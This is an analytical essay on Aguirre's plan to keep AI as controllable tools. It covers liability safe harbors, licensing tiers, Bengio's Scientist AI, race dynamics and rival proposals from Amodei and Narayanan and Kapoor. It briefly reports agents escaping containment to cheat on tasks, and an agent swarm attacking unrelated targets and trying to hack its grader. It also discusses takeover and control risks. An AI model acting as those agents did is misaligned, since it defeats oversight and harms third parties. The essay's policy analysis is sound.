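Developers could return to ordinary fault-based liability through a safe harbor by showing that a system is weak, narrow, passive or guaranteed to be controllable. They would need a safety case approved by an agency or an accredited auditor. Small systems, meaning those at least ten times below the caps (no more than 10²⁶ FLOP and 10¹⁹ FLOP/s), would also qualify, and for them a credible estimate of computation would be enough. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected more than 200 notable models above 10²⁶ FLOP by 2030, which would mean a lot of work for auditors. The essay doesn't say whether a company keeps its safe harbor if an approved safety case turns out to be wrong.

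Under strict liability, a victim does not have to prove carelessness but still has to prove that the system caused the harm. Joint liability helps when several companies were involved in one system. It is less useful when thousands of unrelated agents contribute to a market crash, or when a terrorist gets advice from one of several chatbots and deletes the conversation. Aguirre expects safe harbors to encourage better record-keeping, and signed records attached to outputs might help identify a model, but neither would establish how much the advice mattered.

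Very large disasters are a bigger problem, because a company can't pay more than it has. Suppose a developer worth $500 billion runs a 1-in-1,000 risk each year of causing $10 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $10 billion a year, but the company's own expected loss is at most $500 million a year, a twentieth of that. Insurance would cover the difference only if insurers could pay the trillions themselves, and no one could collect damages after human extinction.

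Aguirre agrees that liability is ultimately the wrong mechanism for preventing large-scale risks. He adds personal liability for executives and board members, including criminal penalties in the worst cases, because fines may not matter much to a rich company. This would probably make them take the risks seriously, but it applies only to gross negligence or wilful misconduct, so an executive who took reasonable care would face no personal penalty.

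Current penalties are far smaller. The Paypers' November 2026 article *New York RAISE Act* puts the maximum fine for a first violation of that law at $1 million, which is 0.2% of the annual revenue at which the law starts to apply to a developer. The SAFE AI Act is closer to Aguirre's proposal because it would make developers liable when their models take unintended actions against third parties.

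### Which systems would need a licence?

The fourth measure sorts systems into five risk tiers. Aguirre hopes that regulation will gradually take over from liability, and that the safe harbors will become lighter rules for the lower tiers.

| Tier | Which systems | Before training | Before deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| RT-0 | Weak in autonomy, generality and intelligence | Nothing | Nothing |
| RT-1 | Strong in one of them | Nothing | Possibly a safety case, depending on risk and use |
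| RT-2 | Strong in two | Registration | An approved safety case and independent audits |
| RT-3 | Strong in all three | Approval of a safety and security plan | A safety case guaranteeing limited risk, controllability and a permanent off switch, among other things |
| RT-4 | Above 10²⁷ FLOP or 10²⁰ FLOP/s | Prohibited | Prohibited |

GPT-4 would be in RT-1 and an expert but passive oracle in RT-2. AGI would be in RT-3, where it is permitted if the developer has prior approval and a very demanding safety case. Only RT-4 is prohibited, and computation alone defines it. This doesn't fit well with the main text, where Aguirre describes the four measures as prohibiting full AGI as well as superintelligence. The difference may be small for now, because no developer can yet give the guarantee required for RT-3. But the developer's own national authority would decide whether AGI training could begin,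 and a government that feared losing a race would have a strong reason to approve its own company's plan.

The tiers also require developers to predict a model's capabilities before training it. A company that expects an RT-2 system only has to register. If the model turns out to be strong in all three properties, the company will have trained an AGI without approval. Aguirre stresses that training produces capabilities nobody predicted. Regulators could test large models at intervals during training and stop a run when the model reaches a higher tier, but Appendix D doesn't require this.

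Aguirre makes no exception for models whose weights anyone can download, and he wants regulators to assume that users will remove any safeguard they can. He also recognises that three properties don't capture every danger, so he would put an expert virology system in a higher tier even if it were narrow and passive.

State laws so far deal mainly with disclosure. SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 15 days, and it protects whistleblowers. The RAISE Act will require similar frameworks from January 2027, with incident reports within 72 hours. Illinois's SB 315 takes effect at the same time. It will also require large developers to have annual independent audits from 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's July 2026 article *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. None of these laws classifies systems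 by autonomy, generality and intelligence or requires a licence.

Two proposals in Congress would come closer to Aguirre's. Transformer reports that Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model, and that the SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies. Both would let the government block dangerous models. Approval before release resembles Aguirre's rules for deployment, but for RT-3 he also wants approval before training. OpenAI's September 2026 incident shows why the earlier check matters, because it happened during research, before a rule about release would have applied.

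## Would these systems stay tools, and would they be enough?

Even if governments could enforce these rules, these systems might not stay tools, and people might want things that only AI agents can provide. Few people have replied directly to Aguirre's essay, so most of these objections come from older debates about tool AI or from people with rival plans.

### Do tools turn into agents?

The pseudonymous writer Gwern Branwen argued in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) that agents have an economic advantage over tools and also learn and reason better. A trading program that waits for a person to approve each trade, for example, will lose to one that doesn't. Agents learn and reason better because they can choose which data to study, when to look something up and how long to think about a hard problem, while a tool has to work with whatever a person gives it. A developer who only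 wants better answers therefore still has a reason to build an agent.

The second argument has held up. Developers used reinforcement learning to train models such as o3 to reason at length. This training makes the models better at answering questions, and it also teaches them to plan. Their answers improve further when they can search the web and run code.

Customers want agents too. OpenAI now offers its personal agents, called Dots, to subscribers who pay $20 a month. According to CNA's October 2026 article *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy*, Mark Zuckerberg said more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up accounts for Meta's agent in a month and a half.

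Aguirre concedes part of this in a footnote to *Keep the Future Human*. He writes that pushing hard on autonomy, generality or intelligence tends to increase the other two, and that it may be difficult to make a very general and capable system that nobody can easily turn into an agent. He suggests training "myopic" systems, which are deliberately bad at planning, or building oracles that avoid questions about what to do. Either approach would make the system less useful. A myopic system would struggle with a long proof, and the oracle would avoid questions like "Which experiment should I run next?"

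### Scientist AI

The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio has made the fullest attempt at a powerful AI that isn't an agent. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) proposed a "Scientist AI" that would explain what it observes and estimate probabilities without having goals. Scientists could use it for research, and developers could use it to check what AI agents are about to do or to help build smarter AI safely. LawZero, a nonprofit that Bengio founded in Montreal in 2025, divides agency into intelligence, goal-directedness and affordances (the actions open to a system). It aims to increase intelligence while limiting the other two, which is close to Aguirre's idea of an expert but passive system.

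Today's language models first learn to imitate human writing and then learn to give answers that people approve of. Bengio thinks both stages can give a model goals that nobody intended. Scientist AI would learn from much the same text in a different way:

1. Software labels most statements in the training data as things that somebody said. It labels only a few, such as measurements and proofs, as facts.
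2. The model learns to explain why people said these things. If many people wrote that the Earth is flat, one explanation is that it is flat and another is that they share a false belief. The model gives each a probability.
3. A user asks whether the Earth is flat, using the label for facts. The model estimates how likely this is to be true instead of predicting what a person would say.
4. A guardrail compares the odds of serious harm if the system answers with the odds if it stays silent. If answering raises them too much, the system withholds the answer.

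Training never rewards the model for what happens after it answers. A prediction that a bank will fail might cause a run on the bank and so come true, but training would not reward the model for that.

Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, prove a limit on the chance that training produces a dangerous model:

P(dangerous) ≤ C × R

To find R, they group all possible models before training by how well each scores on the training objective. R is the largest share of dangerous models in any group. C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. If R were one in a trillion and C were a thousand, the chance of a dangerous model would be at most one in a billion.

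R is plausibly tiny, because serious harm would take many coordinated false answers and few models would give them by accident. C is harder to judge. A model that predicts people well has to represent how they plan and deceive, and training might by chance favour models that use the same mechanisms to choose their own answers. Bengio and his co-authors argue that C is small because nothing in training rewards this, but the theorem assumes it rather than proving it. They specify what the labelling software must do but don't provide a finished algorithm. The result doesn't cover misuse, honest mistakes or agents that people build on top of the model.

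Agents are the biggest problem for Aguirre, because building one would be easy. A program could list some possible actions, use the model to estimate how likely each is to achieve a goal, carry out the best one and repeat. Bengio accepts this in an April 2026 interview with the careers charity 80,000 Hours, and plans to build a safe agent because the world is asking for agents. He would train a single network both to choose actions and to predict harm, so that the part choosing actions doesn't learn to exploit mistakes in the harm predictions.

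Adding this loop is such a small change that an oracle good enough to plan a long project might fail Aguirre's test for passivity and need a guarantee instead. Having the oracle refuse questions about what to do would not help much, since a user could describe each possible action and ask what would happen next.

Nobody has built a full-scale Scientist AI. *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI* (Patriquin, 2026) reports that LawZero had about 40 staff in July 2026 and was working first on a guardrail for other companies' models. LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*. Bengio expects the agent to need about as much computation as the leading companies' models, which is more than LawZero can afford.

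### Would countries with agents beat countries with tools?

Suppose one country uses AI only as a tool while a rival lets AI agents run companies, laboratories and cyber defences. People in the first country get excellent advice but have to read it, discuss it and act on it. The rival's agents work day and night at machine speed. Over time the rival could earn more, discover more and fight better, until the cautious country had to copy it or accept defeat.

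Aguirre answers that states should agree not to race, and that the winner wouldn't keep its power anyway. He writes that the United States and China are racing to determine "which nation superintelligence gets first". He wants the US government to start an "Apollo project" for controllable AI instead of a Manhattan Project for AGI, which he thinks would prompt a Chinese equivalent and make agreement harder. Part of the Apollo project would use AI to rewrite existing software to be provably secure. This would be useful whatever other countries did, since attackers gain less from speed when there are fewer flaws to find.

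Aguirre's point about power applies only to systems that nobody can control. A rival could gain a large advantage from expert-competitive agents, which he thinks might be manageable. His rules would let a cautious country use some agents too, but not the most valuable ones until someone could guarantee their safety, and few governments would accept this unless their rivals did the same.

Such an agreement looks distant. When Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower AI progress in September 2026, the White House pushed back and Beijing denounced the idea as fearmongering, according to Goertzel's *The Depth-Psychology of Dario's Precalculatedly Abortive "AI Slowdown"* (2026). The United States has since taken steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which falls far short of a shared limit.

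### How much would people give up?

Aguirre thinks people would lose "surprisingly little" without AGI. He quotes the economist Michael Webb, who thought models of GPT-4's size could support 20 or 30 years of extraordinary growth even if nobody trained a larger one. He also points to narrow systems such as AlphaFold, which used about a hundred-thousandth of GPT-4's computation. Developers could combine the two approaches by spending half their computation on a general model and the rest on making it superhuman in a few fields. He writes that AI doesn't need to be a nuclear physicist to improve nuclear physics, because we already have human nuclear physicists.

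OpenAI's protein designs from November 2026 support Aguirre. *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* describes how OpenAI's general models used reasoning and code to design new proteins. Specialised models helped supply sequences and choose candidates, and laboratory tests then showed which designs bound to their targets. UA.News puts the success rate at about 11%. This setup is much like the composite systems Aguirre recommends, although its central general model is far stronger than GPT-4. Since the designs still needed laboratory testing, a more independent model might not have saved much time.

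How much autonomy matters depends on how quickly someone can test an idea. In *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery*, Zitnik (2026) explains that AI can generate and score enormous numbers of answers in mathematics and programming because a computer can check each one with very little effort. Biomedical tests are slow, expensive and only partly informative. Laboratories have confirmed several findings by AI systems, but Zitnik describes the full cycle from hypothesis to experiment to revised hypothesis as "still often anecdotal". She expects scientists to keep choosing the experiments.

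Mathematics is a harder case for Aguirre. In November 2026, AI helped prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that had been open since 1859. A proof is an ideal product for a tool, because people can check it without trusting the system that found it. But finding a proof may take a very long search, and under Aguirre's test, a general system with expert ability that searched on its own would need a guarantee, even if it produced only a proof. So a passive tool could have found the proof only if people had closely directed the search. OpenAI's use of 10,000 agents on the Navier–Stokes problem suggests that frontier research in mathematics is moving away from close human direction.

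A sealed system that outputs only proofs should be easier to guarantee than one that sends emails, as long as it stays sealed. Bengio's *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* describes incidents in 2026 in which agents escaped their containment to cheat on tasks.

Biology may be moving the same way. MIT Technology Review Japan's *AIを「発見の主体」に据えるAI企業、科学の営みとのずれ* (2026) reports that Anthropic credited a system of 950 Claude agents with a discovery in molecular biology, while some critics say presenting AI as the discoverer misrepresents how science works. There is evidence that people still contribute a lot. *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science* (Evans, 2026) describes a study in which 6,749 scientists rated ideas that language models had derived from the scientists' own papers. None of the models spontaneously proposed a null hypothesis, such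 as that a supposed effect doesn't exist. Automated judges also agreed only weakly with the scientists. However, OpenAI has released stronger models since the study came out in June.

For now, "almost everything" seems a fair description of what tools can offer medicine, where progress depends heavily on the speed of laboratory work and clinical trials. The phrase is too optimistic for mathematics and software, where a machine can check its own work and waiting for a person takes up a larger share of the time.

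### What does waiting cost?

Aguirre's point that people can recover from waiting but perhaps not from rushing is a good reason to accept some delay, though it doesn't settle how much. Suppose AGI would save L lives a year, the world waits T years, and waiting lowers the chance of a catastrophe that kills all N people alive by d. Waiting saves more lives than it costs if:

d × N > L × T

If AGI would save 10 million lives a year, waiting 10 years for it would mean 100 million deaths that it could have prevented. Assuming a catastrophe would kill all 8 billion people alive, waiting would still save lives overall if it lowered the chance of catastrophe by more than 1.25 percentage points. Bengio and his co-authors cite surveys in which many machine-learning researchers put the chance of a catastrophic outcome from superintelligence above 10%. On those figures, waiting would be worthwhile if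 it removed an eighth of the risk. Counting future generations would strengthen the case for waiting.

The calculation depends on waiting making AGI safer. If less careful developers caught up in the meantime, d could be zero or negative, and the 100 million deaths would not have made AGI any safer. Researchers also need models capable enough to learn from. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) says that a pause in 2023 would have made little sense because models were too weak for researchers to learn much about dangerous behaviour from them. He thinks today's models are excellent for this purpose. Aguirre's limits would leave researchers plenty of capable models to study, so this objection is weaker now than it was when his institute called for a pause.

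### Slow down, or prepare?

Amodei wants to slow progress without stopping it. He thinks AI has been speeding up its own development since about the summer of 2026. He is also worried by an incident involving OpenAI and another AI company, Hugging Face, in which a swarm of agents attacked targets unrelated to their task and tried to hack the system grading them. He fears that within 6 to 12 months, a similar swarm could take over the entire internet.

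Amodei's plan has three parts. Independent evaluators would work inside AI companies with access like an employee's. Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Those countries' governments would then seek agreement with authoritarian ones. He thinks even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger if researchers used it well. In a second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable", but proposes legal speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement.

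Amodei and Aguirre agree that AI is moving too fast, but only Aguirre says where it should stop. If the main problem is that safety research is a few years behind, slowing down, as Amodei proposes, could be enough. But if nobody knows how to control full AGI even after those years, slowing down only delays the danger, and someone still has to decide whether to build it.

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) asks whether the industry should regulate itself at all. He notes that Anthropic is winning the race Amodei wants to slow, and is preparing to go public. Amodei does ask governments to bind his competitors as well. Aguirre goes further and would have governments set the limits, so no company has to judge when its own product has become too dangerous.

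The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor doubt that such drastic measures are needed. In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they too describe AI as a tool that people can and should control, but they expect its effects to spread over decades, as those of electricity did. Factory owners gained little from electric power until they redesigned their buildings and changed how people worked, and the full benefits took about 40 years. Safety concerns also slow adoption. One hospital tool for detecting sepsis did well in its developer's tests but missed two thirds of cases in practice, partly because it had learned to use whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, a clue that came too late.

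Narayanan and Kapoor therefore prefer resilience, preparing society to withstand and recover from harm. For example, after automated trading apparently contributed to the 2010 Flash Crash, new safeguards included circuit breakers that halt trading. They think drastic restrictions would make matters much worse if AI turns out to be a normal technology. Licensing, for instance, could leave AI in fewer hands.

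They are probably right that a new model doesn't transform hospitals or law firms overnight. They would also be right to discount Meta's 10 million accounts. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for at most 3.5% of working hours. Their argument is weaker, though, for harm that doesn't depend on adoption. The agents in the Hugging Face incident didn't need customers or redesigned offices to attack other computers. Resilience, such as Aguirre's plan for provably secure software, would help with such attacks, but a society can't recover from a disaster that leaves nobody in charge.

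### What could still go wrong with tools?

Aguirre asks whether people can manage powerful tools and answers "a clear...maybe". He is referring to systems about as powerful as the best ones of March 2025. Developers have since released much stronger models, and his caps would probably allow many of them, so his "maybe" may no longer apply to every system they would permit.

Controllability can make misuse easier. Someone who wants a chemical weapon today has to find skilled chemists and persuade them to help, and they may refuse. A capable, obedient AI system would remove that obstacle. Aguirre thinks improved versions of current safety training may be enough while developers control access. But users can remove safeguards from models they download, so he wants strict limits on which models developers may release openly. He expects any capability to spread eventually, but these limits would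 allow time to build defences.

He also expects AI to make scams, fake images and personalised manipulation much more effective. He proposes laws against AI systems that impersonate people, and technology that records where images and text came from. He would like everyone to have an AI assistant with a legal duty to put its user's interests first, as a lawyer must for a client.

Job losses would continue too. If AI does nine of a job's ten equally long tasks, the worker can spend all day on the tenth and get through ten times as much work, which could raise wages. Once AI can do the tenth, the employer no longer needs the worker. Aguirre cites economic models with this pattern and argues that stopping short of AGI would keep people necessary. But if customers don't want ten times as much work, the employer can dismiss most of the staff long before AI learns the last task. Aguirre accepts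 that job losses would probably still be huge, and suggests a basic income or a share of assets for everyone, along with payments to people whose data trained the AI models.

Finally, a tool gives power to whoever controls it. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that he now thinks a small group using AI to establish a dictatorship is probably more likely than AI escaping human control, partly because he sees a technical solution to loss of control. Technical safety would not prevent a dictatorship, since a dictator could use a perfectly controllable system. Aguirre's remedies include AI developed by governments and nonprofits, and public funds that own shares in AI companies and pay dividends to citizens. He rejects unrestricted open models because of the danger of misuse, and doubts that they would spread power much anyway, since free alternatives haven't ended the dominance of Microsoft, Apple and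 Google in operating systems. His remedies are not among his four enforcement measures, so a government could adopt all four and still leave a handful of licensed companies in control of the most powerful tools.
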